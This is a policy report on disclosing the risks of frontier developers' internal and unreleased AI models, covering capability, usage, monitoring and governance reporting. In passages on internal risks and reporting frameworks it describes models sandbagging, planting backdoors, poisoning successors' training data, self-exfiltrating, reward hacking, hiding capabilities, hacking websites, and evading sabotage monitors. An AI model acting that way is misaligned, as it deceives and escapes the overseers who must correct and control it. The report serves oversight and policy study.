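# Disclosing the risks of internal AI models to government, investors and the public

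## Unreleased AI models and why outsiders cannot see their risks

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They usually use a new model internally before any customer can, and some models are never released. Staff use these models to write code, run experiments, produce training data for later models and test other models for safety, which is called internal deployment. A model that a developer uses for its own work is an internal model, even if outsiders can use it too. If customers and the public have no access to it, it is also an unreleased model.

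AI companies have held finished models for anywhere from weeks to more than a year before releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, collected the few cases that were public at the time. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

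Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep more of their best models for internal use, for commercial reasons. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest labour, so a model that can do their work may earn the company more if used internally than if sold. And if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market, companies have a reason not to sell access to their best models, because doing so helps competitors catch up.

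### From training to release: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and published its *System Card* (2026) the same day. The card describes the company's tests and decisions, and is the source for the model's history before the announcement.

Anthropic first trained the model on a mixture of web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained it further to act as an assistant. During training, staff tested successive snapshots of the model, including a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which let them measure what it could do without restrictions. Early signs suggested that the model was very capable. Out of concern that it might damage the company's own infrastructure, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) before opening it to widespread use by staff. This was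 the first time the company had held such a review. The model passed, and Anthropic released an early version for internal use on February 24.

Testing showed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore decided not to release it generally and gave access to a small number of partners, only for defensive security work. Anthropic had been using the model internally for exactly six weeks when the public learned of it. The partners probably knew sooner. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that they had access well before April 7.

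Ordinary customers waited longer for a model of this strength. In late May, Anthropic said its safeguards had improved enough to offer such models to everyone, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). On June 9, fifteen weeks after it began using Mythos Preview internally, the company released a successor in two forms, which it described in a new system card. Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was for a few trusted partners and had some of those safeguards lifted.

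Those first six weeks mattered for safety as well as for business. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents Anthropic recorded involved earlier, internal versions of the model, so the company's staff were exposed to its worst behavior. At the time, Anthropic's most recent public risk report covered nothing stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic itself considers significantly less capable. An official who had read everything Anthropic published up to the end of March would therefore have been assessing a weaker model than the one the company was using internally.

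### Two definitions of internal deployment

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization", so a system that customers can use does not count. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. The paper lists AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core systems.

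Charnock and colleagues reason that a regulator may want to know how much a model does on its own inside the company and who checks its work, and that the answers matter just as much if the model is also on sale. They use "unreleased" only for models that no one, or almost no one, outside the developer can access. They accept that these models pose a separate problem, because outsiders can hardly judge what such a model can do or how much harm a thief could do with it.

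The choice of definition affects which models a disclosure rule covers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concentrates on two models in its assessment of misalignment. Trusted partners could already use one of them, Mythos 5. Nobody outside the company could use the other, called Model 2, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used both heavily for coding, agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out by itself) and data generation. A disclosure rule based on the first definition would require a report on Model 2 but not on Mythos 5, while a rule based on the second would cover both.

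Model 2's greater ability is a good reason to examine it closely, but a poor reason to ignore a model that does the same kinds of work. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. On a general index of capability, though, Model 2's lead was equal to only about a month of progress.

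The exclusive definition would also let a developer end its duty to report a model by giving a single customer access. Mythos Preview would have stopped counting as an internal model on the day the first partner received access, even though Anthropic kept using it to write code and generate data.

The second definition is wider in some ways, but it can miss models that the first covers. The August report also mentions a Model 1, roughly as capable as the Mythos models, which Anthropic did not expect to deploy widely inside or outside the company. If staff could use it at all, it would count under the first definition, but it would count under the second only if somebody gave it privileged work. A rule about privileged tasks therefore needs a supplement for powerful models that sit idle, because they can still be stolen.

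### What can go wrong inside the company

The danger that developers have described in most detail is that a model could use the access its work requires to act against their intentions. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, describes how this could happen. The model could do safety research badly on purpose, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Axios reported that Anthropic had raised its rating to "low" by August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

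Stix and colleagues note that a rogue employee could misuse an internal model directly, or tamper with the next model's training so that it stays loyal to that employee. Staff may also have access to helpful-only versions, which never refuse a request.

Theft of a model would give a foreign state, a terrorist group or a competitor the same abilities. A thief needs only its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

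AI research automation, the use of AI to build better AI, could make progress faster than governments can follow, since each model would help build a stronger one. Anthropic's threshold for this was compressing two years of progress into one. In April it concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached that threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". In August it saw signs of acceleration.

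The most speculative risk is concentration of power, for which Stix and colleagues offer a scenario but no example. They fear that a small group with sole use of far better models could, unnoticed, gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions.

How likely any of this is depends on the company's internal safeguards. Stix and colleagues suspected that these would be weaker than the safeguards on models released to customers, because safeguards often make a model less useful and because protecting staff does less for a company's reputation than protecting customers. They called this speculation, since nobody outside could check. Anthropic has since published enough to test part of it. The company used Mythos Preview widely as an autonomous agent in its internal work. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful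 actions on Anthropic's list.

Anthropic monitors its internal models and let David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attack some of the defences. He found several new vulnerabilities over three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues. A worse failure came to light over the summer. In one evaluation, thezvi writes, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This is some evidence for the suspicion that internal safeguards are weak, at least at Anthropic, the one company that has told outsiders this much.

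### Why outsiders get no warning

Product rules commonly take effect when a company puts something on the market. That works when the people at risk are buyers or those near them, but the dangers described above can arise without a sale. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview covered only risks from use inside the company. It left out every route to harm through external use because so few outsiders had the model.

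Other industries have faced this problem. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and new pesticides, and found controls on what happens in the laboratory, including limits on who may handle the material. Some AI laws, including California's SB 53, have begun to impose similar controls, though with gaps.

Informal checks don't work for unreleased models either. When a model is on sale, thousands of customers and independent researchers run into its faults and complain about them in public. An unreleased model has no such users, so its faults show up only in the company's own logs, where only employees see them.

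Journalists have to depend on those same people. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously fast-growing gap between the power of AI and human control over it. The warning deserves attention, but a leak depends on an employee deciding to talk, and readers cannot compare what the employee says with the test results.

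Even members of Congress have trouble getting answers. In August 2026, US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic about the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July. One question was how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed environment in which it is supposed to work. Anthropic replied two weeks later, but Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the company had not answered that question or released the logs.

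Voluntary reports help, because without one the public might not know that Model 2 exists. But the company chooses what to include and when to publish. The August report, thezvi notes, covered events only up to July 15, so it was a month old on the day it came out. Even a company required to disclose risks can only report what it has managed to find out, which may be incomplete. Anthropic admitted that it was less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

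Companies can have good reasons not to release a model. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. Companies may also hold a model back as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A rule that punished companies for keeping models in-house would push them to release the models that worry people most. But outsiders have no way to tell the harmless cases from the dangerous ones.

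### Who could use the information

Governments, investors and the public could all use information about the risks of internal AI models, but their powers differ. Governments can inspect a developer, restrict what it does where the law allows, and prepare defences against an AI ability that is likely to spread. To do this, they need technical detail early.

Investors can respond to a risk by paying less for a company's shares or selling them, and they can sue if the company misled them. They need to know what could hurt the business but have little use for the design of a monitoring system.

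The public cannot order a company to do anything, but it can vote, buy and protest, and politicians and companies both depend on it. It also bears the harm if something goes wrong. Most citizens would have little use for detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses, which would greatly help an attacker.

How much investors learn depends partly on whether a company's shares trade on a stock exchange. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, has been listed for years, as have Meta and Microsoft. All three file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and must promptly disclose certain events. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI began 2026 as private companies that made no such routine reports to the public. But xAI is now part of the rocket company SpaceX, and Anthropic has filed an S-1, the SEC form for registering an offering of shares.

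## Choosing what to report about an unreleased model

Laws that require reports on internal models let developers decide most of the contents, so researchers have drafted lists of what a useful report would include. Charnock and colleagues wrote fifteen questions in four categories, for use in public documents and confidential reports to regulators. The table below lists shortened versions of their questions and the main drawbacks they see in answering them. "Inference" means running a trained model.

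| Category | Questions | Main costs to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How is the model related to the models on sale? How does it score on a few public tests of AI research skill? What share of internal inference runs on internal models? Where is it much stronger than the public models? | Competitors could learn of a new training run long before release. Regular testing takes work. |
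| Usage | What tasks does it do? Does it run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Competitors could copy the company's methods. Regulators and the public may dislike the answers. |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company stress-tested them? How does the model score on tests of misalignment, and of how easily people can monitor it? | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to get around the safeguards. |
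| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which worrying behaviours does it watch for, and how will it respond? How does it update its practices? Who has access? | Weak practices would embarrass the company, which may stop looking for them. |

Whether an internal model was fine-tuned from one already on sale matters because the two have probably had similar safety training, so what outsiders know about the public model is some guide to the internal one. The share of inference matters because a model often does better when it has more computing power to spend on a task, so a company could make its internal model considerably more capable without further training.

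Companies can partly avoid most of the drawbacks of disclosure by publishing a summary and giving the details to a regulator. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies can describe alignment training fairly freely, since that seldom exposes a specific weakness, while details of monitoring systems often would. The drawback of reporting on governance is harder to address, because a company that must report every weakness it finds in its own practices has a reason to look less hard. Confidentiality only partly removes that reason, since a regulator may react badly too.

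For companies that won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would put four items first:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and its planned responses
- how the model's capabilities differ from those of public models in the areas that matter
- what safety mitigations are in place
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

The case for the first three rests largely on what companies already do. Signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI have policies covering internal models that are well ahead of their public ones, and both have said something publicly about monitoring. Answering these questions would therefore take less extra work, but the answers may add little to what outsiders already know. The question about human review requires more, because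 companies must give a number. It also concerns the stage at which an unnoticed error or act of sabotage could pass into later models. The length of unsteered runs arguably belonged on the short list too, since it directly affects how much a model could do before anyone looked.

### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, start from two threats: a model that does harm on its own initiative, and an insider (an employee or contractor) who misuses, steals or tampers with a model. For each threat, the developer reports on means (could the model or person do the harm, and do it covertly?), motive (are they inclined to?) and opportunity (would the company's controls let them?).

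The developer then has to turn this evidence into a safety case, a written argument that a particular use of the model is acceptably safe. This requirement is the biggest difference from the fifteen questions, all of which a company could answer truthfully without claiming that its model is safe enough to use. A safety case commits the company to that claim and to its reasons, so critics can challenge the weakest reason.

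A developer that relies on lack of means is claiming that its model is too weak to do much damage. Delaney and colleagues expect this claim to be the first to fail as models improve. Arguments that a model lacks opportunity are strongest when testers regularly attack the controls. They think motive will matter most in the long run, although it is hard to measure because models sometimes only pretend to be aligned. They ask for evidence on all three so that the case still holds if one part fails.

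Much of this evidence is missing from the shorter list. Delaney and colleagues ask for evidence about a model's motives, including the results of "honeypot" tests, in which a model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. They also ask for cases of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the job, for instance by writing code that passes its tests but doesn't work, and for a record of any odd behaviour during real work, with a deliberately low bar for inclusion. Charnock and colleagues discuss such incidents but leave them out of their table.

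On opportunity, Delaney and colleagues ask whether the model can run commands, how far its permissions extend, whether it can expand them by itself, and how much of its code goes into production without human review. They also ask what part it plays in major decisions, such as whether to approve a training run. If one AI system monitors another, the developer should report what fraction of known bad actions the monitor catches and how often it raises false alarms. The developer should also train some models to attempt sabotage, then report whether its defences catch them.

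The proposals differ most on insiders. Charnock and colleagues ask who has access to the model and what rules apply. Delaney and colleagues want separate counts of the people who can query the model, fine-tune it or reach its weights, and of those who can use versions with reduced safety filters. They also want companies to report on background checks, security violations, the number of staff the company has flagged as a concern, and experiments on whether the model would help someone build a weapon more than public models do. All of this would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide.

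Under the framework, a developer need only show that using its model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This keeps reports focused on what is new, but it is open to objection because the standard loosens as public models become more dangerous. An internal model of the same strength then passes more easily, even though it is no safer.

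### Reporting how far AI builds AI

Both lists include AI research automation among many other subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, would make it a separate reporting duty. *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that ARI's October 2026 proposal would require major developers to disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models. The proposal is meant to inform federal officials. It came while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

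ARI had asked for something similar in August. Its blueprint for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), would have developers file confidential disclosures on research automation every quarter and whenever something material changed. ARI wanted to make sure that the cycle of writing and reviewing safety standards did not miss advances that came from automation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that companies publish information about research automation.

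A duty of this kind is useful because it applies to a company's research as a whole. Reports on single models can miss how little of that research people are doing, because if several models each do a modest part, none of them may look remarkable.

But "how extensively" needs a unit of measurement. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raised this problem when discussing proposals to pause self-improving AI, asking whether it would count if a coding agent improved a training pipeline, or if it ran experiments and selected the best results. A ban would have to define which such activities count. A disclosure rule can avoid that by asking how much of each occurs, although companies would still have to count in the same way.

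**Share of computing.** Charnock and colleagues propose reporting the share of internal inference that runs on internal models, averaged over the month before publication. A rising share suggests that staff are giving these models more work. But their definition of an internal model includes a model on sale if it does privileged work, so a company that writes its training code with its public model could report a share close to 100% without revealing anything about its unreleased models. The measure works better if it covers only unreleased models.

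The choice of unit also matters. Under the paper's proposal, a company could report in tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), hours of chip time or numbers of calculations. Suppose an unreleased model handles half of a company's tokens, and each token takes three times as much calculation as one from the older models. Its share is 50% by tokens and 75% by calculation. A company that could switch units between reports could therefore hide a rise in the model's share.

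**Length of unsupervised runs.** The longer a model works without human steering, the more it can do before anyone notices a problem. Run length is also some evidence of ability. *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in September OpenAI's research agents still needed frequent human help on tasks of more than four hours.

Run length is hard to interpret without the number of agents and their speed. 吕 reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment in August, and that they made over a billion decisions that month. That comes to about 45 decisions an hour for each agent, or 180 in a four-hour run. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active deployments but gave it a lower priority. At this scale, that number looks worth including.

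**Human review of training code.** Of the three measures, this one is closest to a safeguard and under the most pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the new bottleneck at Anthropic, because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. A company in that position can review a smaller share of changes or spend less time on each one, but only the smaller share would show up in the figure. Charnock and colleagues also ask for the review method, and suggest that a later version could count the defects reviewers find. That count would help show whether reviewers were still reading carefully.

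Anthropic has tried to measure automation more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates computing power. IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how the company built its automation index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, then sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude analyzed how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader rated the degree of automation on a six-level scale from the research group Epoch AI.

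By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means a person sets a high-level goal and supervises while Claude does most of the rest. For example, an engineer might give Claude a report of an overnight data pipeline failure and ask it to fix the problem. Claude would then find the cause, write and test a repair, and rerun the pipeline. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

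These numbers are the best that any developer has offered on the question ARI asks, but they're less reliable than they look. 吕 notes that Anthropic admits the boundary between leading and collaborating is subjective, and that comparing companies would need a common method and outside checks. Claude also graded its own contribution. The 26% counts only work above a threshold, so a modest improvement across many tasks could push them all over it at once and make the figure jump sharply.

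Delaney and colleagues suggest other measures that would be harder to argue about, such as a company's spending on AI inference for research compared with its researchers' salaries, or the computing power used for experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. They also accept staff surveys, with precautions about wording and who answers. Anthropic's staff reported an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, according to Charnock and colleagues. A figure like that depends heavily on what staff took "productivity" to mean.

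### A one-page report on an invented model

Suppose a company publishes one page about an unreleased model called Heron. The company, the model and all the figures here are invented, but SWE-Bench Pro is a real public test of software engineering.

| Entry in the report | What a reader can infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heron is a fine-tuned version of the model we sell. | Its safety training is probably similar. | What the extra training rewarded |
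| It scores 91% on SWE-Bench Pro. Our public model scores 90%. | The two are about equal on this test. | Whether a harder test would separate them |
| It finds 38% of the planted flaws in our own hacking test. Our public model finds 9%. | Its hacking ability has jumped, so theft would do more harm. | How hard the flaws were to find |
| It handles 62% of our internal inference tokens, up from 35% last quarter. | Staff have moved most of their AI work to Heron. | The total amount, and how much of it is AI research |
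| Its median run without human steering lasts 14 minutes. | Half of all runs end within 14 minutes. | How long the longest runs last |
| A person reviews 94% of changes to training code. | Six changes in every hundred go in without human review. | Which changes those are, and how careful the reviews are |
| Our monitor caught 88% of planted sabotage attempts. | It missed about one attempt in eight. | Whether Heron could hide sabotage better than the testers did |
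| Our safety team investigates all serious alerts and takes appropriate action. | A team exists. | What it would do, and whether it has ever done it |

Several of these entries look different when combined with totals. Heron's share of the company's inference rose from 35% to 62% over the quarter, but if total inference doubled in that time, Heron's own use grew about three and a half times. If the company makes 5,000 changes to its training code in a month, 300 of them go in without human review. Those could be anything from corrections to comments to changes in how the next model is rewarded.

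The median run length is reassuring mainly because a small share of very long runs barely affects a median. If Heron made 100,000 runs in a month and 1,000 of them lasted more than a day, the median could still be 14 minutes. A regulator would most want to know about those 1,000 runs.

The sabotage figure is more useful than it first appears. If each attempt had an independent 88% chance of being caught, a model that tried five times would have a 47% chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitor, but the monitor would almost certainly catch at least one too. Much therefore depends on what the company does after the first alert, and the page has only a sentence about appropriate action. Charnock and colleagues were right to ask for the planned response as well as the list of behaviours.

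The page also contains nothing about insiders. Delaney and colleagues would put that material in the confidential annex, so a public reader could not tell whether four or forty people at the company were able to copy Heron's weights.

### How reports go wrong

Heron's coding scores illustrate saturation, which happens when models do so well on a test that their scores no longer distinguish them. Charnock and colleagues recommend SWE-Bench Pro and RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but warn that the strongest models may be close to saturating both. Delaney and colleagues list the same two tests for research and engineering skill. For general ability, they suggest tests such as FrontierMath, which covers advanced mathematics, because the best models increasingly saturate the traditional tests of broad knowledge. Any list of named tests will become outdated as models saturate them,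 so a rule would last longer if it required developers to include tests that their best model still often fails, along with measures from real work. Low scores also need careful interpretation, since a model may underperform on purpose to hide what it can do.

An accurate average can hide the riskiest uses of a model. IT之家 reports that in August, Anthropic's live monitoring system blocked about 0.002% of its agents' actions, or about 20,000 out of a billion. The percentage doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were trivial, or how many harmful ones the system let through. A second system, which checks completed work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so most urgent reach a person.

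Delaney and colleagues address part of this problem by having developers focus on their highest-risk internal system, so that averaging across models doesn't hide a dangerous one. The same idea would work within a single model's report. For example, Heron's developer could report the length of the model's longest runs and a separate review rate for the code that sets rewards.

Boilerplate is harder to prevent, because a developer could answer three of the four priority questions with general prose. A sentence such as "we use output monitoring, logging and human oversight" would be true of almost any frontier developer. Delaney and colleagues would require each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion, the full methods behind its tests and a reason for any missing evidence. They cite METR, which left certain sabotage tests out of its assessment of GPT-5 and explained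 that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made them unnecessary.

Under Charnock and colleagues' framework, a routine report may largely repeat the previous safety case if the system's risks have not materially changed. This saves effort, but internal models often change in many small steps that each look too minor to mention. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that developers report every new privileged use, even when they believe the old safety case covers it.

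## Deciding what government, investors and the public are each told

Once a developer has answered these questions, someone has to decide who gets the answers. Publishing a full report would show attackers the company's weak points, but reporting only to officials would leave the people who bear the risk uninformed. The usual compromise is differentiated disclosure, in which government, investors and the public get different information about the same risk, in different levels of detail and at different times.

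In most cases, a company can decide what to tell each audience by asking what that audience could do with the information and what harm could follow if it spread. Attackers might learn a method, and competitors might learn a trade secret or speed up their own development because they believe they are falling behind.

Different parts of a single fact can go to different audiences. Heron, the invented model in the one-page report above, had a monitor that missed about one planted sabotage attempt in eight. A regulator with a list of the missed attempts could insist on a better monitor before Heron got more access. But the same list would show a malicious insider, or Heron itself, which tricks work. The miss rate alone would help an attacker much less, and journalists could still compare it with last quarter's rate or another company's. So the company should publish the rate and send the list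 only to the regulator.

When a fact is useful to an audience but dangerous to disclose, the company can remove detail until the fact is safe to share. If the fact is useless without that detail, the company can share it later. If neither works, the company can at least say that it is withholding something and why, so that people know what to ask about.

### Three proposals for dividing the information

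The idea of telling different audiences different things predates the current worry about internal models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI companies report to government bodies, other developers, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Companies would tell all three about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but would tell only government how they build and use their systems, including future training runs.

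A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which gives it a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. The experts would also advise officials on what to ask for. A government body would need to be able to keep secrets, understand the material, have the authority and resources to act, and be impartial. Kolt and colleagues accept that governments will need time to build this capacity. They suggest different agencies might receive different reports, so that cybersecurity specialists get the cybersecurity material.

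Some information fits more than one category. A new alignment technique, for example, is both part of how a model works and a safeguard, so it could go to government alone or to everyone in the scheme. Sharing evidence of dangerous abilities with other developers helps them look for the same abilities in their own models, but they also learn that such a model can be built and may hurry to build one.

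Stix and colleagues proposed a narrower approach, which they call "targeted transparency". Before using a system internally, a company would write a system card for it. It would then share the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and the relevant government agencies. The idea came from their review of other dangerous industries. Including staff makes particular sense for an internal model because they are most likely to see it misbehave.

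They also suggest that companies could get access to energy and help with security in return for being open with the government. This would give companies a reason to share information, but it would also give the government a stake in the projects it is supposed to judge, which is hard to reconcile with the impartiality that Kolt and colleagues ask for.

The public is not a direct recipient in either scheme. Charnock and colleagues include the public as readers of published summaries. Under their proposal, a company could also tell regulators at once how an internal model is related to the models on sale, and tell everyone else a little later. But their table of fifteen questions has no column for the audience, so exactly what each audience would be told is left open. None of the three proposals lists investors as recipients.

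### Eight items and three audiences

The table below applies the two questions to eight items. The delays are judgments about how long a fact stays dangerous or commercially sensitive, and no law sets them. "Government" means an agency that meets the four conditions above. The investor column assumes a company with listed shares. Anyone can read such a company's filings, so it cannot safely tell investors technical secrets that it withholds from the public. Investors also need to know the effect on the business.

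| Item | Government | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model well ahead of those on sale | Full test results, before wide internal use | Effect on spending and products, in the next regular filing | Its existence and main strengths, within 30 days |
| A jump in a dangerous ability, such as hacking | Results and test methods, within days | Any change to release plans that affects the business, promptly | The area and rough size of the jump, within 90 days |
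| A flaw the model found in widely used software or cryptography | Everything, at once | The public notice, at the same moment as everyone else | What to do about it, as soon as people can act; the method once most users are safe |
| The share of AI research that AI does | Figures and method, every quarter | Headline figure, one quarter late | Headline figure, one quarter late |
| Sabotage attempts that the monitor missed | Every type of attempt, within days | A specific warning if a failure could hurt the business | Overall catch rate, after 90 days |
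| Who can reach the model's weights | Numbers, background checks and violations, every quarter | How badly a theft could damage the business, once a year | Rough numbers and the main rules, once a year |
| A serious incident inside the company | First facts within days, then the logs | Prompt notice if it matters to the business | A plain account within 30 days, and a yearly count |
| Training plans for the next model | Purpose, scale and expected abilities, before training; the full recipe only on inspection | Planned spending, in regular filings | Nothing required |

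Companies would object to several of these cells. Announcing a model within 30 days might spoil a product launch. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview after six weeks of internal use, so the rule would have informed the public only twelve days sooner. It would matter more for a model that the company never planned to mention.

Publishing the share of research that AI does could intensify a race between AI companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors who saw a company shift much of its computing power to internal use might feel they had to do the same. That is the reason for the one-quarter delay. But Anthropic published its August figure in September, so it evidently didn't think the figure revealed much. The public also has a strong claim to this information, because it is among the best clues to how soon more powerful models will arrive.

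Like other reports on governance, a yearly count of incidents could discourage companies from looking for them, but it would be almost useless to an attacker. Representative Casar requested this kind of number when he asked Anthropic how often an internal model had acted outside its container, but he got no answer. Congress could use the number to judge whether voluntary controls work. On the two questions above, Anthropic had little reason to withhold it unless it had no reliable count, and Congress would want to know that too.

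Kolt and colleagues would have companies tell the government more about training than the table lists, including the model's design, its data and how the company rewards it. They argue that regulators without this detail get caught off guard, and cite early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which didn't cover the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. That is a fair reason to tell officials about a training run before it starts, but a weaker reason to send them all these details, because an office that held them for every company would be an obvious target for spies. Inspectors can read the rest on the company's premises when they have a reason to.

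### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide what to tell government, investors and the public about a much more dangerous discovery. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

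Government officials apparently heard about the risk to encryption months before investors and the public. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that private talks began in the summer. Without naming sources, he writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google described unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. They hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

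Accounts differ on what officials did with this knowledge. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Any further work would go to a small team in close contact with the NSA. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, but says it is unclear whether every company complied. The NSA has since pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

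On December 2, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity bodies told the public in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, in a separate notice, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to The Rupture Brief (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*, that notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", leaving readers to reconcile this with the joint statement.

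By then some other companies knew more than the public did. Late on Wednesday, eight technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and the internet security company Cloudflare, jointly backed the government's advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that "we were briefed on something", called it "a big deal" and said he could not give all the details. In another post, since deleted, he suggested that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption (Sabin, 2026, *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*).

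Investors received the same information as the public, at the same time, and had to price it in immediately. MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps* (2026) reports that on Thursday morning bitcoin fell more than 12%, at one point nearing $52,000, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose by roughly a tenth. On Friday evening, bitcoin lost about 10% in half an hour. Berkowitz's *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day* (2026) reports that by 7 a.m. on Saturday, all cryptocurrencies together had lost $203 billion in 24 hours and more than $420 billion in a week. Bitcoin had fallen 29%, from $61,243 on Tuesday to $43,303.

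In a joint statement later that Saturday, December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs and that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards were unaffected. Both companies planned to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedules. They did not name any algorithm, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back by mid-afternoon.

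The disclosure didn't cause all of these losses. Sabin notes that bitcoin had been falling since early September. Berkowitz explains that many cryptocurrency investors trade with borrowed money, so a sharp fall forces them to sell, which pushes prices lower still. More than 500,000 traders had to close positions this way. Even so, the worst of the fall came during the three days when the government had given a warning but the companies had explained nothing.

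### What the disclosure got right and wrong

Telling the government first was right. Officials could use the details to press the owners of sensitive networks to change their systems, and nobody has reported that the methods leaked. The NSA also did well on most of the conditions that Kolt and colleagues set. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. Its impartiality is more doubtful, because an agency that breaks codes might prefer to keep a new weakness to itself. But in this case it told everyone to move to stronger encryption, which is some evidence against that suspicion.

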